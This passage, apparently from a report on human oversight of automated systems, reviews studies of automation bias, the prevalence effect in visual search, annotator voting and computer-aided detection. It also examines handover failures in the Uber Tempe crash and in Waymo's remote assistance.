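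Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have the same effect. A physician who read the same mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might have scored just as badly, and that would not be a bias towards machines. Both groups in the trial had advice from the same chatbot, so the trial compared good advice with bad. It cannot settle the objection because it did not compare the chatbot's advice with advice from another source or with no advice.

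A trial could settle the point by giving three groups of physicians the same cases. Two groups would also receive the same wrong diagnoses in the same words, but one would be told that they came from an AI system and the other that they came from a fellow physician. The third group would work without advice. If the AI group did worse than the group told the advice came from a physician, the difference would be due to trust in machines. If both did equally badly, and worse than the third group, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. A fourth group could read the diagnoses in a colleague's usual terse style, to test whether a chatbot's polished prose adds to the harm.

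Bad advice from a machine can be worse than none, according to older experiments that also measured how physicians did on their own. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues in which physicians read electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity. Correct advice from a computer made them more accurate, but those who received occasionally incorrect advice were far less accurate than they were unaided. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a later experiment in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent, again below their baseline. When explanations were added to the biased predictions, accuracy was 63.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement. It remains open whether bad advice from a machine is worse than equally bad advice from a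 person.

Under either explanation, the 14-point loss matters to an organisation deciding whether to rely on reviewers, because the physicians were free to reject the advice and too often did not. Which explanation is right matters more for choosing a remedy. Warnings about machines may help if people trust machines too much, but if people absorb wrong information from any source, they need a second source to compare it with. A later trial with 72 physicians tested a nudge meant to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

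### A heart-sound tool that got steadily worse

In these experiments each error was a separate event. Schlicker and colleagues, in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, studied whether physicians would notice that a whole system was failing. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. A tool also classified every recording. The researchers told participants that it had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they controlled its answers and made them less accurate in steps. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign that something was wrong.

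Half of the participants saw the tool's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen and answer first, and could revise their answer after seeing the verdict. Psychologists call the second arrangement *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think the case through for themselves. The researchers expected it to protect participants from accepting the tool's errors.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the tool alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the tool, so they were overriding some of its errors. But they still did worse than participants who had not yet seen its verdict. Physicians using the tool did not outperform both the tool alone and unaided physicians in any block.

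Only 12.5 percent of participants reported without prompting that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, the figure rose to 37.5 percent. By the end, the tool was wrong every time. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who realised this could have scored 100 percent by always choosing the one it did not recommend.

Judging first did not help in the last block, where participants who had to answer before seeing the tool's verdict were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the verdict first. Their unaided answers had not become less accurate over the session. Every verdict in that block was wrong, and the fall in accuracy came from participants who gave up an initially correct answer. The evidence that judging first did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. With 24 people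 in each group and widely scattered scores, a simple test on the published averages for that block gives a p-value of about 0.09, although the overall pattern across the four blocks was statistically significant.

A loss of self-confidence may explain what went wrong. Participants who judged first rated their confidence in their unaided answers lower as the session went on, even though those answers stayed equally good. Their confidence dropped sooner than their trust in the tool. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led physicians to blame themselves when they and the tool disagreed.

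A real fault might be slower, subtler or intermittent, and a physician with a patient in the room would have more information than a recording provides. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures may have contributed to the results in the last block. But the findings did not vary with physicians' experience, so the large share of students does not seem to explain them.

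### How a wrong answer gets accepted

Anchoring starts when reviewers see an answer before forming their own. They start from that answer and look for signs that it is right, and if it is wrong but plausible, they usually find some. AI makes this easier than older instruments did. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that a laboratory analyser gives clinicians data to interpret, whereas an AI system gives them the interpretation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgment were noticeably more likely to defer to it.

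People can keep trusting an initial label even when results contradict it. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which doctors treated patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had classified each patient as highly or slightly sensitive to a drug. The drug worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective in the patients labelled highly sensitive and moderately effective in the others. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors made the same mistake.

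Anchoring cannot explain everything, because the physicians who judged the heart sounds before seeing the machine's answer had their own answers as anchors and still gave them up. To defer at that stage, reviewers must believe that the machine is more likely to be right. That belief may come from the machine's advertised accuracy or from experience of its good record.

Reviewers overestimate a machine's accuracy because errors that nobody caught look like correct outputs. If a reviewer sees 100 outputs, of which ten are wrong, and catches four of the errors but never hears about the other six, the machine's error rate will appear to be 4 percent instead of 10. Subtle errors are the most likely to be missed, so reviewers can learn from experience with the machine to check less than they should.

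A visible failure can make reviewers check more carefully for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but a drop fits what participants described in the researchers' preliminary interviews. One had started to verify things again after an AI cited an article that did not exist, and another had stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

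Even people who do check tend to check what is easy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw participants verify the agent's arithmetic, or confirm that a screenshot matched the text beside it, but miss an error elsewhere. Such checks have a clear right answer and take seconds. Finding out whether the agent looked at every relevant page is much harder, and one participant remarked that only individual facts could be checked. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. A test can only detect the kinds of failure its writer thought of. Some participants in the coding experiment asked the agent to check its own work, which takes even less effort and may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

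The last mechanism is the cost of looking. With the error rate *e* and the correction rate *c* from the error formula, let L be the time lost if an error goes uncorrected and T the time that a check takes. Leaving aside any right answers that the reviewer spoils, checking saves time only if

e·c·L > T

Suppose that 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a five-minute check corrects 40 percent of errors, and an uncorrected error takes two hours to fix later. Each check then saves 0.02 × 0.4 × 120 minutes on average, or just under one minute, but takes five, so a reviewer who skips it is behaving sensibly. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed reasoned in much this way, and describe the developers' aim as "efficient, not perfect, oversight".

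The calculation changes when an error could injure someone, because L is then enormous. But the patient bears that loss, while the physician has to do the checking at the end of a long day. Checking can also take up all the time the machine was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which researchers compared AI-drafted replies to patients with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves. An organisation that adds reviewers to catch subtle errors but gives them no more time is relying on them to act against their own interests.

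### Rejecting correct outputs

Reviewers also reject correct answers. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the tool was right 90 percent of the time and the participants were right 81 percent of the time. The participants must have rejected about 10 percent of the tool's correct answers if they corrected none of its errors, and about 21 percent if they corrected all of them.

Such rejections are common among experts. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians often dismiss accurate AI recommendations in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 percent of studies on the subject have found *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even when told it is more accurate. The effect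 is strongest among highly trained people. The radiologists who gave the X-ray software's advice about a quarter of its proper weight fit this description.

Whether reviewers show aversion or automation bias may depend on whether they already have an opinion. A physician who has listened to a heart has a view to defend, while someone who asks a web agent for a price usually has none. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants accepted 22 of 48 wrong answers but rejected only 2 of 48 right ones. No experiment here tested this explanation directly, and some of the heart-sound physicians abandoned correct answers, so having an opinion does not always prevent automation bias.

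Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would make them accept fewer incorrect outputs but reject more correct ones, unless it also made them better at telling the two apart. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment misjudged 26 percent of the correct assertions and recognised 49 percent of the incorrect ones. If they had deleted every assertion they believed to be incorrect, and losing a correct assertion were as bad as keeping an incorrect one, their review would have reduced the number of errors only if more than about 35 percent of the assertions were incorrect to begin with.

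## Rare cases in a long stream of ordinary ones

In most real work, far fewer than a third of a machine's outputs are wrong, and what the reviewer is looking for may turn up once in several hundred cases. Advocates of human oversight often say people are good at such rare cases, but that depends on what is rare.

A case can be rare in the training data, which leaves the software few examples to learn from. It can also be rare among the cases a person reviews, even if it was common in training. Cancer appears in about 3 of every 1,000 screening mammograms, though developers may have collected thousands of cancers to train the software. The rare event can also be an error by the software. If the software is right 99 times in 100, the reviewer has to find one error among 99 correct results.

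A case that is rare in the training data is unfamiliar to the model and perhaps to the reviewer as well. A different problem arises when targets are rare among the cases under review, or when a reliable machine occasionally fails. The reviewer then knows what to look for but hardly ever sees it. Psychologists have studied this second problem closely, and their results are discouraging.

### People miss more when there is less to find

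People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported it in 2005, using an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people in that study missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. A real hiring manager would therefore probably flag a smaller share of wrong scores when they are rare, unlike the imaginary one, who flagged 60 percent at either prevalence.

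The effect may be much larger for very rare things. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Thirty of the 78 items each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players spotted these only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. But people who search for rare things at work also get less practice with the rarest ones. About 0.5 percent of mammograms show a cancer, while one sign of cancer, distorted tissue structure, appears in fewer than 0.05 percent.

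### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets become rare, people give up the search sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study that supports the first mechanism. When targets were rare, people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target.

To test the second, researchers separate two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of low prevalence with prevalence of around 50 percent, drawn from 29 publications. Rarity made the criterion much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but had no consistent effect on sensitivity. Professionals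 and novices did not differ significantly.

Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals did not publish weak results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis. The size of the shift is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt about its direction. The evidence that people stop too soon is more mixed. Stopping early should make people worse at telling targets from other things, but on average they were not worse.

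A stricter criterion can be reasonable. Suppose a reader sees 10,000 images, 100 of them targets, and gives each one a suspicion score. Scores for normal images form a bell curve around 0 and scores for targets form one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares two criteria for this reader.

| | Reports scores above 1 | Reports scores above 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets missed | 16 | 90 |
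| False alarms | 1,571 | 5 |
| Total errors | 1,587 | 95 |

The reader is equally sensitive in both columns. When half of the images contain a target, a criterion of 1 produces the fewest errors. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the best criterion is 3.3, and a reader who uses it misses nine targets in ten. This produces only slightly fewer errors than never reporting a target, which would produce 100. A criterion of 3.3 is best only if misses and false alarms count equally. If one miss counted as much as 99 false alarms, the best criterion would be 1 again.

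Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, questioned whether people really overlook rare targets. They argued that people get used to pressing "absent", press it too quickly, and often know at once that they were wrong. The effect disappeared when they let people correct themselves. Later experiments did not support this explanation, as Peltier and Becker (2017) note in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and Mitroff himself later published the results from the luggage game. Hasty key presses seem to explain many misses in easy searches but not in hard ones.

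### Fifty cancers in a hospital's normal workload

Laboratory volunteers have little reason to care about a missed target, so the effect might not occur among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in the breast screening service of an urban hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old cases, 50 with cancer and 50 normal, to the ordinary workload under invented names. They added them slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50 percent.

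| | Normal workload (prevalence about 1%) | Test session (prevalence 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the normal workload. In the test session, all six readers from the same department found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the session was a test, and people may look harder when somebody is checking. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients were apparently real. They also note that misses rose while false alarms fell, as expected if radiologists used a stricter criterion for flagging a case, although the change in false alarms could be due to chance. The study could not have tested both prevalence levels in the clinic,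 because radiologists would have noticed if half of their patients had cancer. The 30 percent miss rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 44 percent.

If both changes are real, then among 10,000 women, 30 of whom had cancer, readers using the looser criterion of the test session would find about five more cancers than they would in the clinic, but they would also recall about 700 more healthy women. These figures are only a rough guide, because the inserted cases were not a random sample of mammograms.

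### When a majority vote makes things worse

The prevalence effect also matters when annotators label training data, because they too look for rare things. The usual safeguard is a majority vote among several annotators. This fails on ambiguous items because they may have no single right answer, but it can also fail on rare targets that do have one.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. Three specialists in blood disease had supplied the correct answers. The students were told beforehand what share of the images would show cancerous cells. When that share was 10 percent, individual students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells.

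Let *p* be the chance that one annotator recognises a cancerous cell, here 0.489. As in the earlier example of reviewers who split 60 to 40, the chance that a majority of three recognises it is the chance that all three do plus the chance that exactly two do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484

The majority therefore misses 51.6 percent, slightly more than one annotator alone. Voting makes the typical annotator's more likely answer even more likely, so it reduces misses when p is above one half and increases them when p is below it.

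| One annotator misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of seven misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

The formula assumes that every cell is equally hard and that annotators err independently. Neither assumption is quite true, but the students' actual answers showed the same pattern. At a prevalence of 10 percent, misses rose as Epping and colleagues increased the number of votes from one to seven. At 25 and 50 percent, where the typical student recognised most of the cancerous cells, extra votes helped. An organisation that buys more labels per image to be safe may therefore make its rare-case labels slightly worse, and high agreement among its annotators would hide the problem.

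### What annotators learn from feedback

Caruso and colleagues found that trial-by-trial feedback makes people's criterion for reporting a target even stricter. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so people are repeatedly reminded how rare targets are. Without feedback, people may even become more lenient. In some classification tasks, they begin to count borderline items as targets once clear ones become scarce, though searches for hidden targets have not reliably produced this effect.

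If feedback works by teaching people what to expect, an organisation could change their expectations by changing the feedback. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The task was again to spot cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback and were ranked on these. The rest stood in for the images that a client wants labelled, and for every participant, 20 percent of these were cancerous. Among the feedback images, 20 percent were cancerous for some participants and 50 percent for others. The form of the answer also varied, with some participants choosing yes or no and others giving a probability on a slider.

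When 20 percent of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells they were asked to label and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 percent of the others. Balanced feedback reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The images to be labelled were the same in both conditions, and only how often participants saw cancer in the feedback differed.

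Probabilities opened up a second remedy. A participant who answers "40 percent" has noticed something, but a yes-or-no question turns this into a plain no. Epping and colleagues pooled nine answers per image. With 20 percent in the feedback, pooled probabilities led to far fewer misses than pooled yes-or-no answers, which missed 28 percent. The researchers then corrected the probabilities with a formula that stretches and shifts the log odds:

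log odds after = α × (log odds before) + β

They estimated α and β from the images with known answers. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a stated 40 percent becomes 64 percent, which changes the answer from no to yes, while a stated 10 percent becomes 23 percent and remains a no.

Correcting each participant's answers separately made the labels worse, and the pooled result missed about 55 percent of the cancerous cells. The pooled probabilities were consistently too low. For example, about three quarters of the images with a pooled probability between 29 and 43 percent were cancerous. A second correction, applied to the pooled probabilities, moved many of these above 50 percent. Misses fell to about 9 percent, with false alarms at about 3 percent. This is much better than a looser criterion alone could achieve, because the nine people together had most of the necessary information and the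 yes-or-no vote had discarded it.

The researchers also trained image-recognition models on the different sets of labels and tested them against the correct answers. The models reproduced most of the annotators' bias. Models trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24 percent of the cancerous cells, while the labels themselves missed 28 percent. Among models trained on labels from annotators who had received the 20 percent feedback, those trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest. In every case, the models' probabilities were less trustworthy than those in their training labels.

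Two of the six researchers hold positions at Centaur Labs, the company behind the platform. The experiment covered only one task, at a prevalence of 20 percent, which is not very rare. Its remedies also require images with known answers, including enough rare ones. Within these limits, the experiment offers the clearest evidence that an organisation can reduce the prevalence effect without simply exchanging misses for false alarms.

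### Targets the machine leaves unmarked

Reviewers now rarely search scans without *computer-aided detection* software, which marks suspicious areas for them to judge. Kunar tested how such marks affect the search for rare cancers. She taught volunteers to recognise a few types of tumour, then had them look at 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software's marks were deliberately imperfect.

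| Of 1,000 mammograms | With a cancer | Without a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on the cancer | 60 | – |
| Mark in the wrong place | 20 | 225 |
| No mark | 20 | 675 |

Participants missed few cancers when the software marked them, more when it marked another spot, and most when it marked nothing. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that in earlier experiments, people missed more of the cancers the software failed to mark than they would have without the software. Using the software therefore makes reviewers less able to catch its failures.

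One possible reason is that cancer was rarer among the unmarked mammograms. In the table, it appeared in 10 percent of all the mammograms but in only 20 of the 695 without a mark, or 2.9 percent. A reader who notices this will search unmarked images with less expectation of finding cancer, and cancers become rarer among those images as the software improves. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 women have cancer and that software marks 45 of the 50, along with a tenth of the healthy women. About 8,960 mammograms have no mark, and five of them show a cancer, which is one in roughly 1,800. A reader checking for cancers that good software missed is therefore looking for a very rare target, while also being subject to automation bias. Kunar's experiments did not vary the software's accuracy, so they cannot show how quickly readers' performance declines as the software improves.

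Participants missed 29 percent of cancers when the marks appeared together with the image. When they searched and answered first, then saw the marks and could change their answer, they missed 21 percent, with no significant change in false alarms. Answering first had given no protection in the heart-sound experiment. The improvement here came from images with a mark in the wrong place, and searching first made no significant difference to cancers without a mark. Participants took only about half a second over their second look, and Kunar thinks they were trusting the software to have found something they had overlooked. Since they only had to answer "present" or "absent", a participant who mistook a harmless spot for the cancer still got credit for finding it. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* nevertheless concludes from this and earlier work that over-reliance is strongest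 when marks are there from the start.

When the marks were optional, participants viewed them on only 34 percent of images. They missed 32 percent of cancers, compared with 26 percent when the marks appeared automatically, but they also raised fewer false alarms.

In four experiments with 152 participants in all, Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a written message beside the image. On the whole, people still missed more cancers when the software had not flagged the image. The gap was wider when every image had a message, so that a cancer the software had failed to detect appeared next to words such as "Cancer Absent". Participants missed the fewest cancers when suspicious images were labelled with a definite "Cancer Present" and the others had no message. In one experiment, participants instead missed more cancers on images labelled "Cancer Likely" than on images without a message,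 and the researchers could not explain why. No group searched without software, so the experiments can rank the four designs but cannot show whether any of them is better than an unaided search.

None of the participants in these experiments were radiologists, and the simulated software was far less accurate than the AI that screening programmes have since tested in trials with patients. The rates will therefore not carry over to a clinic, but the direction of the effects probably will, since Evans and colleagues found a prevalence effect among specialists much like the one in the laboratory.

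### Slipping known targets into the stream

If people miss targets because they expect few, an organisation can add some. Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007 with a simulated luggage search. Among 1,000 bags, 2 percent of which contained a target, they inserted ten short bursts in which half of the bags contained one and people received feedback. The miss rate for rare targets fell to the level for common ones, but false alarms rose. Later experiments with cell-screening specialists and airport screeners found that bursts also improved sensitivity. But the benefit wears off within a few dozen images.

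*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested mixing fake targets in among the real mammograms throughout screening. It compared this with the double screening used in the Australian state of Victoria, where two people read every mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. In the new arrangement, only one person read each image, and the time saved went into reading the fake targets. This raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 percent, which takes about 700 fake targets for every 1,000 real images.

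In the first experiment, participants looked for a faint letter T. They found more of the real targets with the fakes mixed in, but probably raised more false alarms too, and the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. In the second, the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumours. Hits rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a clinical trial next, but advised against one. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, all untrained, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The comparison was with double screening, so the result suggests that a second reader is at least as good a use of the same time. It does not show that fake targets are useless to someone who reads alone.

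Misleading people about their own performance has much the same effect. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), volunteers who were told that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers, twice as many as most people, went on to miss fewer. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from normal cases did not change. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, misses did not fall. Emphasising the medical importance of the task also reduced misses, and doing so is honest, but radiologists presumably already know that their work is important.

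Known cases can also be used to measure how many cancers a department is missing, which takes far fewer of them. Evans and colleagues did this by inserting only 100 over nine months, too few to change anyone's expectations much. They suggest doing it as a routine audit. Without an audit, a clinic discovers that it missed a cancer only if the cancer shows up later.

### When people catch what the machine misses

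People do catch some of the rare cases that machines miss. The radiologists found 70 percent of the cancers inserted into their normal workload, and a reader that good who searched independently of the software would find many of the cancers it left unmarked. But people don't catch such cases reliably, because they miss a larger share as targets become rarer and when they rely on the machine's marks. Rarity doesn't affect a program with a fixed threshold, which gives an image the same score however many images have passed since the last cancer.

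Readers improve on the software alone only if they find more unmarked cancers than they reject correctly marked ones. In Kunar's second experiment, participants missed 6 percent of correctly marked cancers when the marks appeared with the image and 11 percent when they searched the image before seeing the marks. Suppose that software marks 90 of 100 cancers. At those rates, a reader would discard between five and ten of the 90, and would have to find as many among the ten unmarked ones to match the software alone. Specialists with better software would probably discard fewer. An organisation can avoid this loss by letting readers add findings but not remove the software's, provided it has the capacity to follow up every false mark.

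The choice of reader also matters. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a letter search in which the target appeared in 10 percent of trials, and the students' performance varied widely. Those who searched longer before answering "absent" did much better, and a short test with common targets predicted well how students would do with rare ones. Forcing everyone to slow down has not worked in other experiments, so what helps seems to be persistence, not just time. But persistent readers still need the time, and a manager who judges readers by how many images they clear will select for less persistent ones.

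It is harder to test reviewers on a machine's rare failures than on rare diseases. A hospital can add past cancer cases to its reviewers' ordinary work, but an organisation testing whether reviewers catch its software's mistakes needs examples of mistakes it may not know the software makes. It can plant the kinds it has already seen. Even then, with 50 planted errors, a measured miss rate of 30 percent would be uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way. Planting many more would make errors seem common and make the reviewers look better than they are.

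## Unfamiliar situations handed to a person

An organisation can plant errors of a kind it has already seen, but not situations nobody has thought of. These situations seem to be the best argument for keeping a person involved. A model extends the patterns in its training data, so its output becomes less reliable as cases depart from those patterns. A person can fall back on general knowledge. For example, a driver who has never seen anyone wheel a bicycle across a main road at night still knows that the person will probably keep walking.

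This contrast is weaker than it used to be, because language models learn from text on nearly every subject. But even if the person's judgment is better, it helps only if the handover works, and that has four requirements:

1. The machine recognises that the case is beyond it, or the person notices without being told.
2. The person is paying attention.
3. There is enough time to understand the situation and act.
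4. The person still has the skill to do the job.

If each requirement were met 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would be met only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). Driving is a good test of these requirements because cars record events to within a fraction of a second.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own driving software. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

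| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
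| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Car hits the woman at 39 mph | |

The first requirement failed because the software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. The contradictory labels could have been used to detect that the software was in a situation it could not handle, but they triggered no alert.

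Uber had added the one-second pause in braking because it worried about false alarms. The driver was supposed to step in during that second, but the car did not alert her until it was over. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late to prevent the collision, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under maximum braking and the driver had taken three seconds to take control after an alert earlier in the trip.

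The driver therefore had to notice the danger herself. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react. But the driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing camera. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are uncommon, much as radiologists miss more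 cancers when cancers are rare.

One crash cannot show how often safety drivers fail, and successful takeovers don't lead to accident reports. An attentive driver would probably have understood this situation at a glance, so the crash is consistent with the claim that people understand unfamiliar situations better. But it shows that this advantage helps little if the person isn't looking.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have been a better backup than the driver, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing, it left Volvo's system on, put a second employee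 back in the car, and installed a camera that triggered an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Driverless cars that can stop and ask

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with no one behind the wheel. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a *remote assistance* agent, who sees the scene from a distant office and replies with information or advice. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Waymo says its agents don't monitor cars continuously. An answer takes seconds on average, and the software can reject it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

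This arrangement avoids much of what went wrong in Tempe. Agents don't have to stay alert for hours, because they only need to look when a request arrives, and a car that has stopped can often wait. The software still has to handle anything that needs a reaction within a second or so, such as avoiding a collision. The NTSB is investigating a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, causing minor injuries.

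Waymo reports in its letter that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. But this figure covers the software and the agents together, so it doesn't show how much the agents contribute. The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo argues in its letter that the number of requests means little because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

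A handover can also fail when the car detects the problem and has time to wait. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent an agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past, and nobody was hurt.

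The findings don't explain the agent's mistake. In terms of the error formula, the agent turned a right answer into a wrong one, since the car had already stopped as the law required. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Senator Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That protection is bound to be weakest where the software most needs help, because software that can't detect whether a bus is loading has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

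Unfamiliar situations also tend to come in clusters. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. A team large enough for an ordinary day can be far too small when many cars need help at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed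 more decisively, with less need for human help.

Freeways pose a further problem for remote assistance. In November 2026, California's motor vehicle regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered work zones, as Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. The regulator called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then temporarily restricted its freeway service, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026), and Popa reports that the pause applied in every market. Whatever caused these incidents, remote assistance cannot help if the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one and sends no request. A car that stops in a fast lane to wait for an answer is also a danger. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2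 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

### Bainbridge's argument

These failures fit an argument made long before driverless cars in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants where machines ran the process and a human operator handled abnormal conditions. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the operator with the rest, including the hardest cases. Because the operator no longer runs the process day to day, they get less practice and know less about its current state, which leaves them less prepared for the cases they are there to handle. Improving the machine can make this worse, because rarer failures give the operator even less practice in dealing with them.

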